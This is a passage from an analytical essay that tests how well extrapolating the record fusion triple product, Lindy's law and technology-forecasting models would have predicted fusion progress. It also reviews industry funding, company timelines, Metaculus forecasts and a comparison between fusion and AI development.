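Helion fires two rings of plasma into each other and compresses them with magnets. Wurzel and Hsu list no result under Helion's name. The closest is from IPA, a 2010 experiment that Helion's founders worked on, which reached a triple product of 4.4 × 10¹⁶. Helion intends to burn deuterium and helium-3, which needs a far higher triple product than D-T, though it hopes to manage with a low gain by recovering electricity directly from the magnets. In 2021 it said its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but Polaris only began operating at the end of that year. Helion has also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Without published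 densities and confinement times, outsiders cannot judge how realistic that date is.

Pacific Fusion has no entry either. By 2030, it aims to produce more fusion energy in a shot than its machine stores for that shot. It plans to crush small fuel containers with huge pulses of current, much as Sandia's MagLIF experiment does, but will need a much hotter plasma than MagLIF's.

### Investment and the industry's own dates

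Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years that the Fusion Industry Association has published a figure. The total since 2021 is $14.2 billion, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026).

Commonwealth, Helion, the German stellarator company Proxima and the laser company Inertia together received about half of the year's money. Commonwealth raised another $1 billion in August, bringing its total to $4 billion. After inflation, the industry's funding for the year is roughly what the whole world spent on fusion each year in the early 1980s. Lack of money therefore explains less of any future delay than it did in the 1990s, at least for the leading companies.

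The association also asked 56 companies when fusion would supply the grid. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that 71 per cent expect a plant to do so "by the 2030s", which could mean any date up to 2039. The companies have a strong incentive to give an early date, since they named funding as their main short-term challenge and investors are unlikely to back a company that expects to sell nothing for decades. It is more informative that 29 per cent did not give that answer despite this incentive.

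Five companies have contracts or similar commitments from customers, including Google's agreement with Commonwealth. These commitments show that buyers want fusion electricity, but they don't show that anyone can deliver it. Commonwealth promises power from its first ARC plant in the early 2030s, although Butt and colleagues give the company's date as the mid-2030s. Either date leaves only a few years to learn from SPARC and then build a plant with a breeding blanket, which SPARC does not have.

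### Could AI speed this up?

AI has already helped physicists control plasmas and plan experiments. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a neural network in simulation to operate the 19 control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, and the network then held real plasmas in several shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used another network on the American tokamak DIII-D to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. Saltzman and colleagues used machine learning to find SPARC's most promising operating conditions with far fewer runs of their model. Better AI could also speed up the design of new machines, but design took only a small part of SPARC's schedule. Commonwealth began in 2018, its physicists published the main design in 2020, and most of the time since has gone into making magnets, testing them and assembling the machine. An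 AI that could calculate turbulence reliably would narrow the range of predictions for SPARC, but only experiments in SPARC could confirm them. Materials for a power plant would still have to be tested under fusion neutrons for years.

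## How well would extrapolating the curve have predicted fusion progress?

Extrapolating the curve would have predicted power-plant conditions much too early at every stage. A forecast made in 1978 would have given a date of 1985, one made in 1984 a date of 1990, and one made in 1995 a date of 1999. No magnetic machine had reached those conditions by December 2026.

### Three tests of a straight line

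The simplest forecast draws a straight line on a logarithmic chart from T-3's value in 1969 to the latest record and extends it. By 1978 the record triple product had risen 1,200-fold in nine years, to Alcator A's 2.4 × 10¹⁹ keV s per cubic metre. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by 1,200^(6/9), or 113, to reach 2.7 × 10²¹ in 1984. Alcator C reached 1.2 × 10²⁰ that year, so the forecast would have been 23 times too high.

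The table repeats the test from 1984 and 1995. "Power-plant conditions" means a central triple product of 5 × 10²¹.

| Forecast made in | Doubling time since 1969 (years) | Predicted record | Actual record | Overshoot | Power-plant conditions expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.9 | 2.7 × 10²¹ in 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 23-fold | 1985 |
| 1984 | 1.2 | 5.7 × 10²² in February 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 72-fold | 1990 |
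| 1995 | 1.7 | 4 × 10²⁶ in December 2026 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 500,000-fold | 1999 |

The second overshoot is calculated with early records that lack exact dates placed in the middle of their years. Counting in whole calendar years instead raises the overshoot to about 90-fold.

Extrapolating from different records also gives poor predictions. Without the two Alcators, a line from T-3 to PLT in 1976 predicts a triple product for 1991 about 350 times JET's record that year. Using the Japanese figure for JT-60U instead of TFTR's record still predicts power-plant conditions in 1999.

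The date is a fairer test of the extrapolation than the 500,000-fold overshoot in the triple product. By December 2026, the predicted date of 1999 was already 27 years too early. The overshoot is a poor measure of the error because nobody would want a triple product of 4 × 10²⁶. At ITER's planned density and temperature, it would mean a confinement time of 200,000 seconds, more than two days, but half the fuel would fuse in under a minute. Once a plasma ignites, better insulation only makes it harder to control, so the curve would have flattened around 10²² even if fusion had succeeded on time.

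The Astral Codex Ten review extrapolates its own trend line to a commercial reactor in 2005. It puts the triple product needed for Q = 1 at 5 × 10²¹, about five times the value for a modern tokamak, which may be why its date is later.

### A curve that bends

Since growth was slowing, a forecaster might have fitted a curve instead. A parabola fitted to the logarithms of the records allows the growth rate to fall steadily. Its results are mixed:

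- **From 1978**, it predicts 2.0 × 10²¹ for 1984, which is 17 times too high. The first six records show almost no slowing, so the parabola is nearly a straight line.
- **From 1984**, it peaks at 2 × 10²⁰ in 1988. TFTR's record was four times higher than that.
- **From 1995**, it has already peaked, at 7 × 10²⁰ in 1993, so it predicts no further record. That has been right for more than 31 years.

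A parabola has to fall after its peak no matter what machines people build, so the last result is less impressive than it looks. Someone who trusted the parabola in 1984 would have concluded that tokamaks could never reach Q = 1, just before three much larger machines came into full use. In 1995, they would have concluded the same about power-plant conditions.

### Money and machines instead of years

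Extrapolating by money spent instead of by year, on the theory that progress depends on effort, would have made the prediction for 1979–1991 worse. The record triple product doubled ten times from 1969 to 1978, while the United States spent $3.3 billion on magnetic fusion (in 2000 dollars). At the same cost per doubling, the $7.9 billion spent from 1979 to 1991 would have produced 24 more doublings. Extrapolating by year gives 15, and the actual number was fewer than five. The spending-based prediction was further off because spending rose while each doubling became more expensive.

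Counting machines works much better. Four new machines took the record from T-3's value to Alcator A's, multiplying it by 5.9 each on average. Applying that factor to the next three gives:

| Machine | Predicted triple product | Actual triple product |
|---|---|---|
| Alcator C, 1984 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET, 1991 | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR, 1995 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The first two predictions are close. The third is six times too high, but TFTR and JET ran at the same time, so they could reasonably count as one step. Over the whole period, each new record-holder multiplied the record by 4.5 on average. Another step of that size would bring the record to 3.6 × 10²¹, within the range of 3 to 6 × 10²¹ that different confinement formulas give for SPARC.

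This rule counts only machines that broke the record, and nobody can identify those in advance. The Astral Codex Ten review lists five medium-sized tokamaks that started up between 2002 and 2020, and none of them came near the record. The rule also doesn't predict when anyone will pay for the next large step, only what that step might achieve.

### Lindy's law

Under Lindy's law, something that has lasted for a certain time will, on average, last about as long again. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends it as a default for forecasting against people who dismiss the growth of AI because every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees that exponentials flatten, but points out that this doesn't show when they will. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but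 it continued. The 1984 parabola also levels off too early.

He advises modelling whatever drives a trend, if possible, and using Lindy's law only when the causes are unknown. In his version of the law, a trend that has lasted t years has a t / (t + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. He counts seven years of rapid AI progress from 2019, which gives a 7/9 chance, or about 78 per cent, of at least two more.

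The same formula can be applied to the three fusion forecasts, by asking how likely the trend was to last until it reached power-plant conditions:

| Forecast made in | Age of the trend (years) | Further years needed | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 9 | 6.8 | 57% |
| 1984 | 15 | 6.4 | 70% |
| 1995 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 85% |

The trend fell short each time. This is weak evidence against Lindy's law in general, because all three checks were of the same trend and an outcome with a 15 per cent chance does sometimes happen. But the formula uses only the trend's age, so the probability it gave rose while growth was slowing.

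Alexander could reply that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. By 1995 the slower trend that began in 1978 was 16.6 years old, with a doubling time of 3.3 years. At that rate, fusion would have reached power-plant conditions in another 8.8 years, and the formula gives a 65 per cent chance that the trend would last that long. This forecast is more cautious, but it still rates the trend as more likely than not to last, and it didn't.

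A better reply is that anyone following fusion in 1995 could have predicted a long gap in progress. They knew that the existing tokamaks were near their limits, that no larger one was under construction, and that a large tokamak took many years to approve and build. The airspeed record, Alexander's own example, similarly stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next kind of aircraft.

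Knowledge of the causes now suggests that the record will be broken sooner than extrapolation implies. The standstill in the tokamak record has lasted almost 32 years, so Lindy's law gives it an even chance of continuing until about 2058 and only a 14 per cent chance of ending within five years. But *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the company building SPARC as saying that the machine was about 80 per cent complete in August 2026. SPARC is designed to beat the record almost eightfold, and it is close enough to running that 14 per cent is far too low.

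Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, has noticed a Lindy-like pattern in the promises of a fusion reactor. When fusion research was 10 years old, people told him that a reactor was 10 years away, and after 20 years they said it was 20 years away. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) said a commercially viable reactor might be more than 50 years away. Lindy's law therefore predicts early success if applied to the rising triple product record but a long delay if applied to the wait for a reactor, and it gives no basis for choosing between the two.

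Turchi doesn't think the pattern has to continue. People used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. He credits frequent, quick rounds of testing for that success, and worries that fusion experiments are too large and expensive to allow them.

### What studies of other technologies show

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each starting from a past date and using only data from before that date.

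They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. The typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is then:

**error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)**

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it dominates in long forecasts based on short histories.

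The formula can be tried on the fusion record, with growth in place of falling cost. From 1969 to 1995 the record grew by an average of 50 per cent a year, and K was 0.69, equivalent to a factor of two. That is very noisy. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell at a similar pace, about 40 per cent a year, with a K of only 0.24. Someone using the model in 1995 would have given these chances of the record passing 5 × 10²¹:

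| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 54% |
| 2005 | 80% |
| 2026 | 97% |

Error bars improve the forecast for 2000, but even with them, the chance of no growth by 2026, which is what happened, was only about 2 per cent. Farmer and Lafond usually estimate the trend from only the last five yearly changes. With that window, the chance of no growth was about one in six, but the typical error by 2026 was a factor of almost 40,000 in either direction, which is too wide to be useful. The model also fits the record imperfectly, because a record can't fall and in most years it doesn't change.

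Wright's law forecasts a technology's cost from total production rather than time, assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which used a database of 62 technologies, found that Wright's law performs almost exactly as well as extrapolating by year, because production usually grows exponentially while costs fall exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives Wright's law a slight advantage, but the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

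These findings offer little support for extrapolating the triple product. The technologies in the databases were mostly products already on sale, such as chemicals, televisions and solar panels. Sales paid for improvements, and manufacturers gained experience with each unit they made. Nobody has sold a fusion plant, so there is no production history to use in predicting costs with Wright's law.

The samples also favour technologies that worked. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by what was available, and long price histories rarely exist for products that never reached a market. They then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the evidence of improvement was too weak, including electricity from nuclear fission, whose cost rose. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster can't know beforehand whether a technology will improve.

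Farmer and Lafond's results may carry over to fusion, since they studied cost simply because they had data for it, and their method doesn't require knowing why a technology improves. From 1969 to 1995, fusion looked like an unusually fast and noisy member of their sample. They also warn against relying on experts instead, because official and industry forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Their work therefore gives good reasons to put wide error bars on any fusion forecast, but not to expect the old growth rate to return.

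### The 1980 law

The most consequential forecast based partly on past progress is the US Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which set a goal of running a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". By 1990, the country was to operate an engineering device with at least a burning plasma, meaning one heated mostly by fusion itself. Congress explained that "major progress" over the previous decade gave it confidence, and that a lack of money rather than technical barriers was limiting further progress.

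The law's dates were later than the curve implied. A straight line drawn in 1978 reaches power-plant conditions in 1985, five years before the law's engineering device and about 15 before its demonstration plant. The law also did not require that plant to compete with other sources on price. Even so, the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

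As of December 2026, the engineering device was 36 years late and the demonstration plant about 26, and no magnetic machine had produced a burning plasma. The law called for the fusion budget to double within seven years but left funding to the annual budget process, and the increase never came. The law's implied forecast that Congress would keep paying was wrong within a few years, so its technical forecast was never tested.

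### The 2022 review

Jeffrey Heninger reviewed *The Future of Fusion Energy* anonymously in 2022 and identified himself in a later essay. He argued that progress had stopped because medium-sized tokamaks had reached their limits, and that it would restart with ITER and the new magnets. He forecast an 80 per cent chance that someone would "get fusion" by 2035, and 90 per cent by 2040, but did not extrapolate the curve.

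By this he meant a gain above 5, either in a steady plasma or in a machine firing at least once a second. Selling fusion power to the grid would also count. He gave separate probabilities for each project, including these:

| Project | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 30% by 2025, 70% by 2030 | Missed 2025; about 80% complete in August 2026 |
| Helion | 5% by 2025, 20% by 2030 | Missed 2025 |
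| ITER | 50% by 2035, 70% by 2040 | D-T operation due in 2039, gain of 10 in 2044 |
| Tokamak Energy | 10% by 2030, 30% by 2035 | Best triple product about 1/160 of the value for Q = 1 |
| Type One Energy and Renaissance Fusion | 50% by 2035, 70% by 2040 (each) | No results in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables |

Only Heninger's two forecasts for 2025 have reached their deadlines. He thought both events unlikely, so the results are weak evidence of how good his judgement is. His ITER forecast was more clearly wrong, since ITER's own schedule now rules out success by 2035 and makes it very unlikely by 2040. In 2022 he wrote that ITER had largely kept to its schedule since 2014.

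A fusion researcher disagreed in a comment on the review at the time. He had heard from inside ITER that further delays were coming, and he warned that its first plasma would be no more interesting than the one in a fluorescent lamp. He also expected China to build BEST before its planned large tokamak, CFETR, which Heninger had given a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Both points have held up. Another commenter noted that an experiment with a gain above 5 is not a power station, and thought commercial electricity might take 30 years even if Heninger's most optimistic dates came true.

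Heninger's overall forecast relies on having many projects. If the six projects' chances in the table were independent, and those for 2030 did not improve afterwards, the probability of at least one success by 2035 would be about 98 per cent. Heninger gives 80 per cent, so he assumes that the projects would tend to fail together, for example because high-field magnets or the control of sudden plasma collapses proved harder than expected. ITER is no longer a candidate for 2035, so most of the remaining probability rests on SPARC.

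Heninger's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that SPARC will exceed a gain of 5 by 2030 now looks high. The machine is about a year behind the schedule he used, and its first campaign aims only for a gain above 1. Its predicted gain of 11 would fall to about 4 if the confinement time were 15 per cent shorter than the standard law predicts. The wording may also be disputed, because SPARC's full-power shots will last about ten seconds, which is not obviously a "steady state", though Heninger plainly meant to include SPARC. In 2025 he wrote that he still endorsed most of the predictions.

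### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of volunteer forecasters. One of its oldest fusion questions, *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service* (2016), had a median answer of November 2041 in mid-2025. Half of the combined forecast fell between May 2034 and September 2055. In December 2024, the median was December 2040, so it moved 11 months later in about half a year.

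The page for another question, Mati_Roy's *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (2020), lists related medians from autumn 2025:

| Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Scientific gain of at least 5 | July 2037 |
| Fusion energy at least equal to the electricity used | October 2043 |
| First yearly profit by a private fusion company | October 2046 |
| Fusion supplies 0.1% of the world's primary energy | July 2051 |

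The first date is surprisingly late if laser shots count, because NIF had already reached a gain of 4.1 that April. Only 32 people had answered that question, so it deserves less weight than the power-plant question, which about 250 had answered. Wording had also caused trouble with Mati_Roy's earlier question about ignition, which closed as "ambiguous" in December 2022, 11 days after NIF's first shot with a gain above 1.

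The Metaculus volunteers are much less optimistic than Commonwealth, the leading company. Commonwealth's 400 MW ARC plant would easily exceed the question's 100 MW threshold, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company expects it to run in the early 2030s, close to the 25th percentile of the Metaculus forecast. The volunteers' median date is about a decade later than the company's, which seems a sensible allowance for the delays that have affected almost every large fusion machine so far.

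### The comparison with AI

Some AI forecasters have used fusion as a benchmark. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on a forum about AI and forecasting, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can, should take at least as long as commercial fusion. Scientists understand the physics of fusion, agree on a design that should work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. According to the post, AI had no agreed theory or design, and its largest projects cost tens of millions.

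One reply to the post was that track records matter more than detailed plans, because experts kept underestimating the difficulty of fusion and overestimating that of AI. Another was that well-understood projects often go unbuilt, while surprising technologies are developed without a plan. Events since then have supported the replies more than the post. AI has advanced far more than fusion, and its progress, like that of tokamaks from 1969 to 1995, did not depend on a complete theory.

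Heninger (2025), in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, finds that the fusion and AI industries have similar structures. Each has about ten major players, and building something impressive in either costs around $1 billion. His main argument is that their cultures differ. Fusion companies cooperate, and Commonwealth even sells its superconducting tape to competitors, whereas AI companies race each other. A commenter replied that fusion has not yet had its "GPT-3 moment", the point at which a working system convinced people that the goal was within reach. Heninger thinks a gain above 5 in SPARC would qualify, but the commenter would wait for a plant that produces more energy than it uses.

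The differences between AI and fusion matter more for forecasting than the culture does. AI companies can sell each model and use the income, and the investment it attracts, to develop the next, while a tokamak below breakeven produces no net energy to sell. Developers can train and test a new model within months, but JET set its record eight years after its first plasma. Several AI companies also work at the frontier in parallel, so a failure at one doesn't stop the trend, whereas Europe and Japan spent decades waiting for ITER. AI can also help build better AI, but a fusion plant does little to speed up the next one.

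The record fusion triple product stopped rising when the next machine became too expensive for anyone to approve, not when physicists reached a known physical limit. AI progress has also depended on ever-larger investments, so it could slow for the same reason, but the fusion curve can't be used to predict when.

Forecasters don't expect AGI to end fusion's delays quickly. In January 2025, Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) put the chance at 12 per cent, based on 35 forecasters. Even with perfect designs, supplying a tenth of the world's energy would require building thousands of large plants within five years.
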